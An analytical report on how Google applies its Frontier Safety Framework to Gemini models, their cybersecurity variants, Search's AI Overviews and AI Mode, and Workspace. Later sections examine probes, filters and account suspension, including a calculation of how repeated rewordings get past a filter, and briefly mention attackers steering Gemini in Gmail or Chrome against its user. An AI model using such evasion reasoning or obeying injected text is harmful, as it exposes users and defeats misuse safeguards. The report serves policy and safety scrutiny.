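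In AI research, general ability and the dangerous skill are more closely related, but by July the claim that 3.1 Pro was still the most capable model had become doubtful. In the 3.6 Flash card, Google DeepMind lists results for both models on ten benchmarks, and 3.6 Flash is ahead on all ten. On MLE-Bench, which tests machine-learning engineering, it scored 63.9% against 42.6% for 3.1 Pro. Google chose which benchmarks to list, and they favor the coding and office work that it built 3.6 Flash for, so 3.1 Pro may have remained better at other things. Still, machine-learning engineering is close to what the Framework's AI research levels cover, so a 21-point increase needed more explanation than the statement that there was no material gain.

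Google DeepMind reports that 3.5 Flash-Lite, from its cheapest line, scored 54.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, the same as 3.1 Pro. On Terminal-bench 2.1, which tests work in a computer's command line, Flash-Lite was far behind, with 54.0% against 73.8%. Google reports extra cyber tests for 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash but mentions none for Flash-Lite. It doesn't explain the difference, but the lower Terminal-bench score may be the reason, since hacking involves a lot of command-line work.

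### How small changes add up

The benchmark results in Google's model cards show how much the Flash line's performance changed between the full assessment of 3.1 Pro in February and that of 3.7 Flash in August.

| Benchmark | 3.1 Pro | 3.5 Flash | 3.6 Flash | 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 (long software tasks) | 12% | 37% | 49% | 65% |
| Terminal-bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 73.8% | 76.2% | 78.0% | 85.8% |
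| GDPVal-AA v2 (office work, as a rating) | 965 | 1349 | 1421 | 1525 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 42.6% | 49.7% | 63.9% | Not listed |

Some of the individual steps are modest. Terminal-bench scores rose by 2.4 points, then 1.8, then 7.8, for a total of 12. Google compared 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash with 3.1 Pro, the last model it had fully assessed, as the Framework intends. The weak point was its judgment that these gains were immaterial in the Framework's domains. Google published no measurements supporting that judgment outside cybersecurity, and for cybersecurity it published only the verdict.

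The full assessment of 3.7 Flash is therefore a useful check on that judgment. In February, Google had found that 3.1 Pro could give accurate and actionable CBRN information, but not the novel or complete instructions an attacker would need at critical stages. Google DeepMind reports that some of its experts obtained accurate and actionable information from 3.7 Flash across the whole course of an attack, in both scenarios tested. Google judged the model to be below the CCL because the average red-teaming score was modest and the experts had to steer it explicitly to get some of the details. But it had crossed the alert threshold for CBRN, as well as the one for cyberattack.

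Between February and August, the Flash line probably passed a CBRN warning level that 3.1 Pro had not reached. The first model to pass it may have been 3.7 Flash, which scored 82.1% on LABBench2, a test of practical biology research, compared with 76.1% for 3.6 Flash. It may also have been 3.5 Flash or 3.6 Flash, for which Google reported extra tests only in cybersecurity. Part of the change could also come from the tests, since Google revised the Framework in April and may have changed the scenarios or the threshold.

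One can read this as a success for the safety buffer. Google had claimed only that models released before the next round of tests would not reach a CCL, and 3.7 Flash did not reach one. The finding supports the earlier releases of 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash, which are mostly weaker than 3.7 Flash and so are unlikely to have reached a CCL. It also fills a gap in their cards, which, like the card for 3.5 Flash-Lite, rule out CCLs but not the lower Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs). Google introduced TCLs two months after it tested 3.1 Pro. But Google had the 3.7 Flash results only after 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash were in use.

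Google DeepMind also launched 3.7 Flash before the full Framework report was ready. In the original August card, it wrote that the report "will be published shortly", and it later replaced that sentence with a link. The card did include the verdicts and a few sentences of reasoning for each domain, much more than Google had provided when it launched Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Under the reasoning Google gave in February, the buffer protects later models only in domains where the tested model is below the alert threshold. Once a model crosses that threshold, the next version might reach the CCL before the next regular tests. Google gave this as its reason for the extra cyber tests on 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash. The buffer no longer applied to CBRN or cyberattack when Google released 3.8 Flash, about three weeks after 3.7 Flash, but Google DeepMind mentions no extra tests in either domain. It refers only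 to "our assessments", which may have included extra tests.

Cybersecurity is a further reason to want those details. In its launch announcement, Google attributes the improvements in the shared core of its 3.8 models partly to "rigorous training in the highly demanding domain of cybersecurity". In the card, it concludes that 3.8 Flash has no meaningful new capabilities or material gains in the Framework's domains, which include cyberattack. Both statements could be true, since the training may have improved programming in general or made the model better at repairing flaws than at exploiting them. However, readers cannot check this, and of all the reliance statements in the series, this one most needs published test results.

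Google's conclusion is also more cautious for 3.8 Flash than for 3.7 Flash. Google says that 3.7 Flash "did not reach" any TCL or CCL, but only that 3.8 Flash is "unlikely" to. This distinction is right because Google tested 3.7 Flash but judged 3.8 Flash from a related model's results.

The ordinary safety scores can change while this conclusion stays the same. The 5.4-point worsening of 3.8 Flash on the multilingual test is almost as large as the 5.45-point improvement Google reported for 3.6 Flash over 3.5 Flash. Google revises these tests between cards, so one can't simply add the figures, but scores can evidently move this much in either direction within a few months.

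Google's current range now includes models outside the Flash line. Gemini 4 Argon has its own safety report from October, and *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced another model in that series on 18 November.

### What Google published about its cybersecurity versions

In 2025, Bankston named cybersecurity as one of the specialties for which Google might release a fine-tuned model without separate results. Google has since released two such models, and neither has its own entry in Google's model card index.

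*Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) shows how much fine-tuning can change a model's cybersecurity skill. It describes a model that Google built on 3.5 Flash and trained to find, confirm and repair software flaws. When Google ran both models the same number of times on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, the Cyber version found 55 distinct confirmed problems and ordinary 3.5 Flash found 47. The Cyber version also clearly outperformed 3.6 Flash on a harder internal test without safety guardrails. Google's cloud security team used it to find a memory flaw in a sensitive service, and the model then wrote a completely reliable exploit that bypassed two standard defenses.

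Popa and Flynn give no Framework result for this model. In the card for ordinary 3.5 Flash, Google concluded after extra tests that the model was below the cyber CCL, but that conclusion doesn't automatically apply to a version that Google trained to be better at closely related tasks. The gain on V8 was about 17%, which might be far too small to matter for the CCL, but outsiders can't tell without knowing how close 3.5 Flash was to that level.

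Google has published many performance figures for the successor, 3.8 Flash Cyber. SC Media's *Google launches Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber* reports that the model scored 86.2% on CyberGym, a benchmark of real software vulnerabilities. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 83.6%. Google also reports that the model succeeded more than 70% of the time on an internal test of finding flaws in 20 programming languages, and scored 47.2% on an outside test of repairing flaws, just below a leading competitor's 47.8%. Google says it prioritized repair over offensive skills such as exploitation.

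None of these figures is a Framework result. Google does not mention the Cyber version in the 3.8 Flash card, and in the launch announcement it mentions the Framework only in describing the safeguards on ordinary 3.8 Flash. The card's conclusion is that 3.8 Flash has made no material gain over 3.7 Flash in areas such as cyberattack. It would be surprising if that also held for what Google calls its most capable cybersecurity model, which suggests that the card does not cover both models, even though they share a core. Google may have assessed the Cyber version separately and not published the result.

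Most of what Google has disclosed concerns access. The Cyber version has "more permissive" safeguards for cybersecurity, so Google offers it only to trusted defenders. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* sets out the conditions. Google runs background checks on organizations that apply. Those it accepts may give access only to their internal security teams, must track how employees use the model, and may not share or resell access. They may use the model to analyze malware or simulate an authorized attack, but only for defense or academic research.

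These restrictions may make the release acceptable even if the model is very capable. Google doesn't say whether it used the Framework's exception for small, private releases. SiliconANGLE reports that the program had more than 650 participants at launch, which is a lot for a small release.

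## The customized Gemini in AI Overviews and AI Mode

Search is probably where most people come across Gemini. AI Overviews, the short summaries above the ordinary results, had reached 2.5 billion users by May 2026, and AI Mode had reached more than one billion a month, according to iPhone in Canada's *Google Search Gets Its Biggest AI Upgrade in 25 Years* (2026). People have to open AI Mode themselves, but AI Overviews appear whenever Google's systems determine that a summary would help. Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* says that users can't turn them off, though after each search they can apply a filter that shows only web links.

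When Google launched AI Overviews, it said they used a customized Gemini model. The published Framework results are for standard models, so they apply to Search only if the customization did not change dangerous capabilities, or if Google has since stopped customizing the model.

### How Search produces an answer

Google's current guide for website owners gives the example of someone who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds. Google's ranking systems first find relevant pages in the Search index, the company's catalogue of the web, and the model receives snippets from them. The model may then write further searches, such as one for the best herbicides and another for ways to remove weeds without chemicals, which Google runs at the same time. Google calls this query fan-out. The model writes its answer from the pages these searches return, and Google adds links to pages that support it. According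 to a Google document reproduced in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026), the company chooses the links partly by the ranking systems' signals of relevance and quality, and partly for variety and a clear layout.

AI Mode works in a similar way, but it can also draw on shopping data and on the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts about people, places and things. It keeps track of earlier questions in a conversation. In *AI in Search*, Google's head of Search announced a Deep Search option that can run hundreds of searches for a single report (Reid, 2025).

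An answer in Search therefore depends heavily on the pages the ranking systems find, and the same weights would produce a different answer from different pages. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (March 2025) says the company aims to keep AI Overviews off highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics. AI Mode may return ordinary links instead of an AI answer when a query suggests that someone is at risk of self-harm.

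AI Overviews and AI Mode can use more than one model. *Google Search with Gemini 3* (Reid, November 2025) announced that Google would begin sending the hardest questions in both features to Gemini 3, at first for paying subscribers in the United States, while faster models handled the simpler ones. Someone who asks a simple question and then a hard one may get answers from two different models without knowing it.

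### The models Google has named

| Date | Feature | Model, as Google described it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | AI Overviews | A new Gemini model "customized for Google Search" |
| March 2025 | AI Mode, as an experiment | A custom version of Gemini 2.0 |
| May 2025 | Both, in the US | A custom version of Gemini 2.5 |
| November 2025 | AI Mode, for paying subscribers in the US | Gemini 3 Pro |
| January 2026 | AI Overviews, as the worldwide default | Gemini 3 |
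| May 2026 | AI Mode, as the worldwide default | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| November 2026 | AI Mode, as the default for everyone, and the hardest questions in AI Overviews | Gemini 4 Hydrogen |
| December 2026 | AI Mode, as an option for paying subscribers | Gemini 4 Neon |

*Generative AI in Search* (Reid, 2024) gives the first description of the model, and Google kept the word "custom" for the next year, then dropped it. Google doesn't apply the word to the model in the November 2025 announcement, in Google's *Just ask anything*, which PPC Land (2026) dates to 27 January, or in Google's *A new era for AI Search* from May. Google's Search page now introduces Hydrogen without the word too.

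Google may have started using the standard models. It brought Gemini 3 Pro to AI Mode on the day it released the model, the first time it had done so, which left little time to train a separate Search version from the finished model. But the Search team could have worked from earlier checkpoints, or Google may have dropped a word that meant little to the public. Google's product pages are unreliable evidence here. In July 2026, *AI in Search* still attributed both features to a custom version of Gemini 2.5, although Google had already announced newer models for both.

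As of early December 2026, the default model in AI Mode is Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google also uses the model for the hardest AI Overviews questions. *Google AI Mode Gets Gemini 4 Neon For Subscribers* (Schwartz, 2026) reported on 3 December that Pro and Ultra subscribers can choose other models, including Gemini 4 Carbon and now Gemini 4 Neon.

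It is less clear which model writes the ordinary AI Overviews. Google appears not to have named a new default since January, and the name "Gemini 3" already covered both 3 Pro and 3 Flash. Flash seems more likely, because Google had said it would keep faster models for simpler questions. Google also stopped showing the model's name at the top of the AI Mode page in mid-November (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Drops Gemini Label From AI Mode Header*).

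### What Google has said about the customization

Customizing a model for Search could mean training it further or only connecting it to the search engine. Google's early descriptions of AI Overviews fit either meaning. In 2024, Reid wrote that the model combined Gemini's reasoning and planning with Google's Search systems, and the March 2025 document describes a customized model working with ranking and the Knowledge Graph.

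Google said more about AI Mode in the same document, partly explaining its "custom training". It used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many responses and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Google rewarded the model for statements that were likely to be accurate and were supported by its sources, and encouraged it to look up additional facts. Google was also training the models to decide when to include a link or a picture.

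This kind of training changes a model's weights, so AI Mode ran a modified Gemini 2.0, not just the standard model connected to a search engine. Google did not disclose how extensive the training was, which checkpoint it started from or whether AI Overviews used the same weights. It doesn't seem to have published a similar explanation for any later model in Search. If Google trained a frontier model this way today, the Framework would require the lighter check.

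Google described other tests in the March 2025 document. For AI Overviews, it used its long-standing program of search-quality ratings, side-by-side comparisons and adversarial red-teaming. For AI Mode, it used trusted testers and internal evaluations. Google discusses problems such as inaccurate answers, misread satire and answers that appear to take sides, but doesn't mention the Framework. It may have assessed these models for severe risks separately, but this document is not evidence that it did.

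### What a model card's list of channels establishes

The Gemini 3 Pro card includes AI Mode among the places where Google distributes the model, but the list covers "the Gemini family of models, including Gemini 3 Pro", not that model alone. In the 3 Flash card, Google DeepMind says only that it distributes the model similarly to 3 Pro. AI Mode is on the lists for 3.5 Flash, in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), and for 3.8 Flash, but not on the list for 3.7 Flash, which Google released between them. None of these lists includes AI Overviews.

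A listing connects AI Mode to a set of test results, but it could be accurate even if AI Mode ran a version with extra training for Search, because that version would normally still count as the same model. The listing also doesn't show whether AI Mode uses the model by default, offers it as a menu option or sends it only the hardest questions.

A product's omission from a model card is even weaker evidence. When Google made Gemini 3 the default for AI Overviews in January 2026, its only general-purpose Gemini 3 models with cards were 3 Pro and 3 Flash. Presumably one of them, or a version of one, was generating AI Overviews worldwide. Yet neither card mentions the feature, and according to Google DeepMind's index, the company last updated both before the change. Perhaps Google lists AI Mode because people can pick a model by name there but not in AI Overviews.

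So 3.7 Flash may have run somewhere in Search despite its card, or it may never have. Google relied on 3.7 Flash's test results for 3.8 Flash, so people who used 3.8 Flash in AI Mode depended on tests of a model that Google may never have offered in Search. For 3.5 Flash, the AI Mode default from May, Google relied on tests of 3.1 Pro. If Google also trained 3.8 Flash or 3.5 Flash further for Search, the conclusion from those tests has to hold first for the model itself and then for its Search version. Google has published its reasoning only for the first step.

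The index doesn't help with Hydrogen because its latest entry is from a week before *Google Search gets a major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Stein, 2026) announced it.

### How often AI Overviews go beyond their sources

A model card also can't show how well the finished product works. Google wrote in March 2025 that AI Overviews generally don't hallucinate the way other chatbots might, because it designed them to show only information that good web results support. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery tested this claim from outside Google in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026).

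Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, the researchers entered 55,393 trending searches into Google from a server in Virginia, using a fresh browser profile each time so that earlier searches would not affect the results. An AI Overview appeared for 13.7% of the searches. The rate was 64.7% for searches phrased as questions and 9.5% for the rest. They then had a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split the overviews into 98,020 factual claims and compare each claim with the pages Google had cited.

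| Result of the comparison | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| The cited pages clearly support the claim | 84.6% |
| They support it only in broader terms | 4.4% |
| They conflict with one another | 1.4% |
| They contradict it | 2.7% |
| They don't address it | 7.0% |

The researchers count the last three groups, 11.0% of the claims, as unsupported. The average overview contained about 13 claims, so between one and two lacked support. In one overview, the model wrote that the crewed Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but according to the cited pages, the mission would only loop around it. In another, it named a Coachella ticket seller that none of the sources mentioned.

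The checking seems to have been reliable. Two people reviewed 100 of the language model's verdicts and agreed with 98, and the model had been too lenient in the other two. But an unsupported claim isn't necessarily false, and the ticket seller may have been correct. The researchers also left out social media and video pages, which made up about 14% of the cited links, so they would probably have counted a claim as unsupported if its only source was a YouTube video. More than half of the searches were about sports, so the average may not hold for medical or legal questions.

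Xu and colleagues found that the cited websites were on average more credible than the other first-page results, but that a source's credibility had almost no relation to how faithfully the overviews reflected it. Better sources alone would probably not make the overviews more faithful. They also found that nearly 30% of the cited domains did not appear on the first page of results, which they take as evidence of a separate selection system. Query fan-out could explain much of that, since a page may rank highly for one of the model's own searches but poorly for the user's.

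None of this could have come from a Gemini 3 model card, because the error rate depends on the pages that Search retrieves, the instructions the model receives and any extra training. The rate may also have changed as Google replaced the models. Google reports benchmarks in its cards for work such as programming and warns in general terms that the model may hallucinate. The researchers describe the model behind AI Overviews as custom, but they cite Google for this, so their study isn't independent evidence that the customization continued into 2026.

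The Framework mostly doesn't cover errors like these, because a wrong detail about a Moon mission does no severe harm. A product can therefore be well below every Critical Capability Level and still be wrong quite often.

### Whether the Framework results extend to Search

There is a good case that Google's test results for the standard Gemini model also apply to the Search version for weapons and cyberattack risks. Both start from the same foundational training, which is where most of the Search version's knowledge of chemistry or software flaws would come from. Training it to write short answers with links is unlikely to add much to that knowledge. If Google also made the Search version faster and cheaper to run, it may well be weaker than the model Google tested. A summary that stays close to public web pages also adds little to what a searcher could already find, which limits the harm.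 Someone planning an attack would have little reason to use AI Overviews when they could question a Gemini model directly, at length and with their own tools.

This argument is stronger for AI Overviews than for AI Mode, which now does much more than summarize. In May 2026, Google announced agents in Search that monitor the web continuously, tools that the model programs while answering, and a service that phones businesses for the user. The test results apply to such a product only if Google's testers gave the model similar tools.

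The main reason for doubt is that Google hasn't disclosed how it trained the customized model. In its one explanation, Google says it trained the model to be more accurate and to find more supporting facts. Those qualities are useful in a search engine, but they would also help someone trying to assemble a dangerous laboratory protocol. Gemini 3 Pro stayed below the weapons threshold partly because the instructions it gave were not complete or detailed enough, and live retrieval could supply some of the missing details. The testers may already have allowed for this, but Google DeepMind doesn't say in the model card for 3.7 Flash whether the model could search the web during the expert tests. Still, a determined person could find the same pages without the model, so retrieval would probably have to make a large difference to move a model from well below the threshold to above it. That is less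 reassuring for 3.7 Flash, which has already crossed the alert threshold.

The results for harmful manipulation are the least likely to carry over. Google tested 3.7 Flash in one-on-one conversations and found that its influence on people's beliefs and behavior was below the alert threshold. An AI Overview is a single answer at the top of a results page. Many readers may not realize that a model wrote it, and they are less likely to check it. Xu and colleagues cite a randomized field experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%. They also cite an experiment with mock search pages in which AI summaries shifted people's attitudes and support for policies.

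Even a weak effect could matter with an audience this large. If ten million people looked up a ballot measure and a slanted summary changed the mind of one in a thousand, that would be 10,000 people. A study with a few hundred participants could easily miss an effect that small.

It is harder to say who would be doing the manipulating. Google treats this domain as a form of misuse, but a person who types a question into Search isn't trying to manipulate anyone. An outsider would have to get past Google's spam protections and publish pages that rank well enough for the model to repeat them. Google also seems cautious about politics, where Xu and colleagues saw an AI Overview for only 7.5% of searches. Severe harm by this route therefore looks unlikely because of how Google runs Search, and the conversation tests provide little evidence either way. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its tests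 may not bring out everything the model can do, and that attackers could use it on a larger scale without safeguards. Experiments with realistic search pages would provide better evidence about AI Overviews.

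## Safeguards for Gemini 4 when it runs inside products

Google judged the Gemini 3 models that it fully tested to be below every Critical Capability Level (CCL). It could therefore accept a modified version of one of them, even in a product with weaker filters, as long as the changes added no dangerous ability. That reasoning may no longer work for Gemini 4, because Google reportedly could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon, launched around 1 October 2026, had reached the CCLs for biological weapons and cyberattack. Google's safety case for such a model has to rest on safeguards, so they must be present wherever the model runs.

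Argon's release fits that account. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Google first gave the model to selected cybersecurity teams. *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) specifies that these teams got it without cyber guardrails, so the protections against weapons misuse may have stayed in place. Developers, businesses and consumers had to wait until 13 October, when Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced their access in *Gemini 4 Argon*. This sequence doesn't prove that Argon reached a CCL. Google also restricted 3.8 Flash Cyber to trusted defenders, without saying how close that model was to any threshold.

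### Why a less capable model may still need safeguards

For most of its smaller Gemini 3 models, Google relied on the results of a larger one. Those results can show that a smaller model is below a CCL only if the larger model is clearly below it. Suppose the cyber CCL corresponded to 70 points on a scale of hacking skill. If the larger model scored 60, a less capable one would score lower and also be below the CCL. But if Google knew only that the larger model was between 65 and 80, a less capable one could be at 40 or at 72, so the comparison wouldn't show whether it had reached the CCL.

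This matters most for Hydrogen, which Google is bringing to all Search users worldwide (Sood, 2026, *Google brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search with smarter answers*). *What Gemini 4 Hydrogen means for your Google searches* (Owen, 2026) describes it as a fast model whose main job is better query fan-out. Such a model is probably weaker than Argon at planning an attack or advising on laboratory work, and it may be far below both CCLs. To establish that, Google would need to test Hydrogen itself or compare the two models on the dangerous tasks. The comparison could take fairly little work. If Argon solved most of a set of hard hacking challenges and Hydrogen solved almost none, Google would have little reason to repeat the full cyber assessment.

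Without such evidence, Google would have to treat Hydrogen as a model that might have reached the CCLs and protect it accordingly. Google could also argue that Search itself makes misuse difficult. It wrote in 2025 that using AI Overviews differs from talking to a chatbot, and a short summary is hard to question for hours. The argument is weaker for AI Mode, where people can keep asking follow-up questions.

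### The layers of protection around Argon

Google DeepMind's October report on Argon describes several kinds of protection. Google builds some into the model during training and applies others at inference time, when the model is processing a request. After launch, Google monitors use and can act against accounts. It reserves some access for trusted organizations, including those in its Fairwind Program. The report also covers AI control, the practice of monitoring and restricting a model in case it acts against its developers' wishes. AI control mainly addresses misalignment, so the other protections matter more for misuse.

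Google tests how much of the range of harmful uses the misuse safeguards catch (coverage) and how well they hold up when someone tries to get around them (robustness). The chapter on these tests covers cyberattack and CBRN but has no separate part on harmful manipulation, which Google assesses as a capability elsewhere in the report. That would make sense if Argon, like earlier models, stayed below the manipulation CCL. The omission also means that people probably still depend on a capability result for manipulation through AI Overviews, although such results carry over less well for manipulation than for any other domain.

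The report's chapters on misuse are organized by type of risk and safeguard, and none of their headings mentions Search or another product. If Google measured coverage with the Gemini app's filters, the result applies to AI Mode only if AI Mode uses the same filters with similar settings.

Some safeguards, such as probes, are specific to one set of weights. A probe is a small classifier that estimates whether a request is harmful from the numbers inside a model as it processes the request. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, reports that pairing probes with a language model prompted to act as a second classifier gave the best accuracy with little compute. Since a probe takes very little compute, it can check every request and send only the doubtful ones to the second classifier, which takes much more. If the probe passed on 1 percent of a million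 daily requests, the second classifier would check only 10,000.

The paper's findings informed the probes that Google now uses in public versions of Gemini. If Google trained one of them further for Search, the numbers inside the model would shift, and a probe built for the original might become less accurate. A distilled model would normally need a new probe, because a smaller network represents information differently. A filter that works only on the text of requests and answers avoids this problem, although Google might still have to adjust it for a product that gives the model long web pages.

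### Access without the cyber guardrails

Defenders want fewer guardrails because they may need the same help as attackers. Kovacs reports that Argon found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide. A hospital's security team might need a working exploit to judge how serious such a flaw is, and a filter that blocks exploits would block the team too.

The Fairwind Program makes up for the missing guardrails by controlling who uses the model. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes the participants as a trusted group of Google Cloud customers, government agencies and cybersecurity partners. Google DeepMind gives healthcare and telecommunications providers as further examples of high-priority defenders. Organizations must pass background checks and have each employee log in individually with a second form of identification that a fake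 login page can't capture. A stolen password should therefore not be enough to reach the model, and the organization can trace a suspicious request to a person.

These controls are all separate from the model. If Google put the defenders' version of Argon into Search, users would get it without the cyber guardrails or any vetting. A good robustness score for the public version is not evidence about the defenders' version, which lacks the guardrails that produced the score. Google needs a separate argument for accepting each version, even if their weights are identical.

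Whether the capability findings apply to both versions depends on how Google removed the guardrails. If it only switched off filters, the model's capabilities are unchanged. If it also trained the defenders' version to refuse less often, results from capability tests that had already worked around refusals would probably still hold. Training on security work would be a stronger reason to test again because it could make the model more capable, as the gains of the Cyber version of 3.5 Flash suggest.

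### Gemini 4 Carbon in AI Mode

Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, describes it as Google's strongest model, with state-of-the-art abilities in cybersecurity and long tasks. People have to pay for it and select it to use it in Search, although Google's Search site calls it "our new frontier model in Search", which could suggest that it answers everyone's questions.

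Selected cyber defenders got Carbon first. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced its release to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November. *Gemini 4 Carbon Now In Google Search AI Mode* (Schwartz, 2026) reported its arrival in Search the same day. Using it in AI Mode required an AI Ultra subscription, which starts at $100 a month in the US, according to *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026). Subscribers also had to be at least 18, have a personal Google account and live in a supported country, and their daily use was limited.

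Under these conditions, every request to Carbon in AI Mode comes from an account that Google can monitor and suspend. The daily limit also makes it harder to try hundreds of variations on a refused request. But Google doesn't check why a subscriber wants the model, and the price may have more to do with computing costs than with safety.

Subscribers choose Carbon by name, so AI Mode probably runs the standard model with Search's tools. But Google could have trained the model further for Search without changing its name, as it did with earlier custom models.

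Google DeepMind's model card index had no entry for Carbon on 23 November, almost two weeks after its wider release. Google may have published a card elsewhere or added one since. Argon's entry, by contrast, is dated 13 October, the day of its public release. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented Google's approach to the model's safety on the same day.

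Google may well have assessed Carbon anyway. It calls Carbon its "next frontier model", which would require the full assessment. The Framework's exception for small, private releases might have covered the release to defenders, but not the one in November. If Google instead counts Carbon as a later version of Argon, it would have had to start with the lighter check.

The Argon report can't fully replace a report on Carbon, because Carbon is the stronger model. Keverenge writes that Carbon uses more tokens, the small units of text a model processes, to explore a problem and check its own work. This makes it better at fixing a fault that spans several parts of an app. The same persistence could help someone carry out a multi-stage attack, a kind of attack that Gemini 3 Pro could not complete in Google's tests.

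If Google already treats Argon as a model that may have reached the cyber CCL, it could treat Carbon the same way without measuring exactly how much stronger Carbon is. But it would still have to decide whether Argon's safeguards were enough for Carbon. The Framework has no cyber level above the CCL, so a model that has reached it can become much more dangerous without crossing another threshold. Suppose a filter misses 2 percent of harmful requests. Google might accept this if each miss saved an attacker a day's work, but not if it saved a month's.

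### What protects someone who searches without an account

Many people use Search without signing in, and in at least some countries they can use AI Mode that way too. The table compares a signed-out Search user with someone who uses Argon in the Gemini app or through the API, which lets developers build Gemini into their own software.

| Safeguard | Gemini app or API | AI Mode without signing in | What is disclosed and what is inferred |
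|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Part of the model | Probably present, but weaker if further training has eroded it | Google discloses that it trains in safeguards; their survival in a Search version is inferred |
| Filters and probes | Work on requests and answers | Could work without an account | Google discloses that it uses them with Gemini; their use and settings in AI Mode are inferred |
| Account enforcement | Google can act against a user or developer | No account to suspend | Google discloses enforcement for Argon; the gap in Search is inferred |
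| Vetted access | Only for approved organizations | Does not apply | Follows from Fairwind's published terms |

Training is the safeguard most likely to carry over into products, because a model's refusals don't depend on who is asking. It is also the one a product team could weaken by accident. If Google rewarded a Search model for finding more supporting facts and gave it few examples of requests to refuse, the model might become more likely to help with dangerous requests.

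Filters can work just as well for an anonymous user. Google (2026) wrote in its February progress report that it adds safety filters and "conditional system instructions" outside the model. These instructions are presumably given to the model only in certain situations, such as when a question concerns self-harm. Google describes both measures as protection against harmful or inappropriate content in general, so they may differ from the filters it relies on for weapons and cyberattacks.

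In AI Mode, filters also have to check more than a short typed question. Common Sense Media's *Google Search*, a review of the AI features in Search, reports that attaching a photo or file to a search automatically moves the user into AI Mode. A filter that covered only typed words could miss a request inside a photo. Filters also have to handle dangerous material that the model finds on a web page and repeats in its answer.

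Search is so large that strict filters could block many legitimate requests. If AI Mode handled a billion requests a day and its filters wrongly stopped one in a thousand, they would block a million legitimate requests daily, including some from nurses asking about poisons and students reading about malware. That would give Google a reason to set the filters more loosely than in a specialist product. But a false alarm does less damage in Search than in a chatbot, because AI Mode can show ordinary links instead of an answer, so Google could even make the filters stricter.

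The clearest loss is Google's ability to suspend accounts. Suppose a filter stops 98 percent of harmful requests and an attacker tries 50 wordings. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent. If Google suspends the account after five blocked requests, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10 percent. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, and the attacker could open another account, but the same filter protects much better when Google can stop someone from trying again.

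If a user has no account, Google could still block their device or network address. But an attacker can change these fairly easily, and many innocent people may share one address, for instance at a school. Google may well have better ways of recognizing repeated attempts, since it has long defended Search against automated traffic.

The API has a related weakness. Google DeepMind notes in the 3.7 Flash card that other companies can use its models through the API, subject to its terms. If someone misused Gemini through a travel company's chatbot, the account would be the company's, and Google might not know which customer sent the request. It could suspend the company, but that would cut off all the other customers too. So "API" in the table covers both a developer Google can identify and users it may not be able to tell apart.

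Vetted access can't work for anonymous users, but Google gets part of the benefit by offering Carbon only to subscribers and giving everyone else Hydrogen. This separation may not last, because Gemini 3.6 Flash soon overtook 3.1 Pro on the benchmarks Google listed. If the default model in Search improves as quickly, people without accounts could soon be using a model about as capable as today's Carbon. Google would then need stronger evidence that training and filters were enough on their own, or it would have to require a login for the new model.

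## Gemini in Workspace and Chrome

Everyone who uses Gemini in Gmail has an account, so Google can trace misuse there more easily than among anonymous Search users. But Gemini in Gmail can read private messages, and in Chrome it can click buttons and fill in forms on websites where the user is logged in. An attacker who influences the model could use it to harm the user. This risk depends on what Google has connected the model to and can arise without any change to the model's weights.

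### The models in Gmail, Docs, Drive and Meet

Google Workspace is a suite of office apps that includes Gmail, Docs, Drive and Meet. Gemini appears in a side panel and in built-in features, such as summaries of long email threads and Help me write, which drafts replies. *Google brings Gemini email summaries and writing tools to more Gmail users* (Sood, 2026) reported in November that Google was extending both features to more workplace and school accounts. In September, Google (2026) announced that Gemini could also work across the apps, so someone reading mail can ask for a strategy document and find it saved in Drive.

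Google used to be more specific about the model behind these features. In May 2024, it announced that the side panel now used Gemini 1.5 Pro. On its current privacy page for Workspace customers, last updated on 6 October 2026, Google describes the models Gemini uses as "a collection of models from Google's rich repository".

In its product notices from the summer of 2026, Google named the image model in Classroom (Nano Banana 2) and the video model in Vids (Omni Flash). It did not name a Gemini version when it announced new ways to refine drafts in Gmail, edit text in Docs or ask questions about files in Drive. One possible reason is that Google uses several models for these features, such as a small one to summarize threads and a larger one to write documents. In that case, no single model card would cover Gemini in Workspace.

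The privacy page also leaves open whether Google customizes these models. Google promises not to train or fine-tune the models behind Workspace's AI features on customers' data without their permission, but it could still have trained them on other emails and documents. Much of the personalization evidently comes from retrieval. A system called Workspace Intelligence finds relevant messages, files and calendar entries and passes them to the model. This approach would work with a standard Gemini model.

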